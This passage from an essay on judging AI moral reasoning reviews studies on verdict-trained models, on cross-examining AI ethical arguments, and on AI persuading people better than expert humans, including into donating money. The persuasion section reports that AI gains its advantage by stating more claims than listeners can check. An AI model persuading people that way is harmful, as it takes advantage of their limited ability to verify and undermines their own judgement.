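Training made the model more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options. It didn't make the model better at resisting a one-sided story, and it made it slightly worse at interpreting fables. ("Validity" in the paper's title means roughly that a judgement holds up, not that a conclusion follows from premises.) De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a system rewarded for reaching verdicts will take its premises from the easiest source, usually the question itself. They trained only one small model and ran each version of the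 training once, though two variants showed the same pattern. The fables are also a limited test of moral judgement. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model judges well because its answers are consistent.

Another approach is to cross-examine a system about its reasons. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, asked nine AI systems for verdicts on 200 ambiguous dilemmas. One of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the kind of argument each system had given and asked the standard critical questions for that kind. Someone who argues from consequences, for example, should be able to say how likely those consequences are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, another of the nine, then scored whether the answers were reasonable, relevant and sufficient. The two systems agreed about 90 per cent of the time on whether a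 defence had failed, and people decided the remaining cases.

About 18 per cent of the scored defences failed on at least one count, but only 2 per cent contradicted themselves or abandoned the original argument. More often, a system qualified its claim when questioned, and its defence lost marks for insufficient support. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't show whether a qualification was justified. This is a serious limitation in ethics. A defender of line 2 who hears about Lisa and adds an exception for her may be improving the principle or evading the objection, and could get the same score either way. A utilitarian and a Kantian can also both pass while defending opposite verdicts, as the method intends. The method catches contradictions and false premises, which are the easiest flaws to confirm.

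### Being convinced

A reader who finds no flaw in an argument may just have been persuaded by it, and AI systems are now very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

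The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from producing more information, faster. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it. Checking a claim often takes much longer than stating it, so someone who hears twenty claims in ten minutes will have to take most of them on trust. More information can strengthen a case if each point supports the conclusion separately, but if the conclusion needs every point to be true, each new one makes the argument less likely to be sound, even if the list sounds impressive.

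In the last experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Singer would presumably welcome the donations. But the canvassers were raising money for the same charity, so a better conclusion can't explain the AI system's advantage. Someone it persuades can still write down the premises afterwards and judge them one at a time, but she may already have donated by then.
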